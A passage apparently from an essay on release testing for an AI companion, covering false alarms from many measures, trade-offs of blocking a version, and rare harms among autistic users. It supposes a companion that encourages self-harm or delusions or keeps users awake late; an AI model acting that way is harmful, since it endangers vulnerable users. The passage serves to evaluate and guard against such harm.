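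Testing more groups and outcomes makes false alarms more likely. With four groups and one measure of harm, the chance of blocking a harmless version is about 10%. With ten measures for each group, it could exceed 60%. The company should therefore base the decision on one main measure and use the others to understand what went wrong.

Needless restriction also hurts people. In the example with 1,000 users, blocking the companion would protect 30 people but deny 970 others a small gain. The total gain from releasing it, 194 points, exceeds the total loss of 30, but each harmed person loses five times as much as each of the others gains, and may have nobody else to talk to. The company can often avoid this choice by finding and removing whatever caused the harm. If the warmer tone helped most people but kept some awake until four in the morning, the company could make the tone optional and test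 the companion again.

If a company blocks a new version, it should block it for everyone, because excluding only autistic people would take the companion away from those of them who benefit. Existing users can keep the current version while the company works on the new one.

The most serious harms are too rare for this rule to detect. If none of the 175 autistic people using the new version became suicidal or psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%. Independent clinicians should investigate every such case, and the company should pause the release if the conversations show that the companion encouraged self-harm or a delusion. After release, the company would need to give users and their families an easy way to report harm, and it should keep asking people why they quit.
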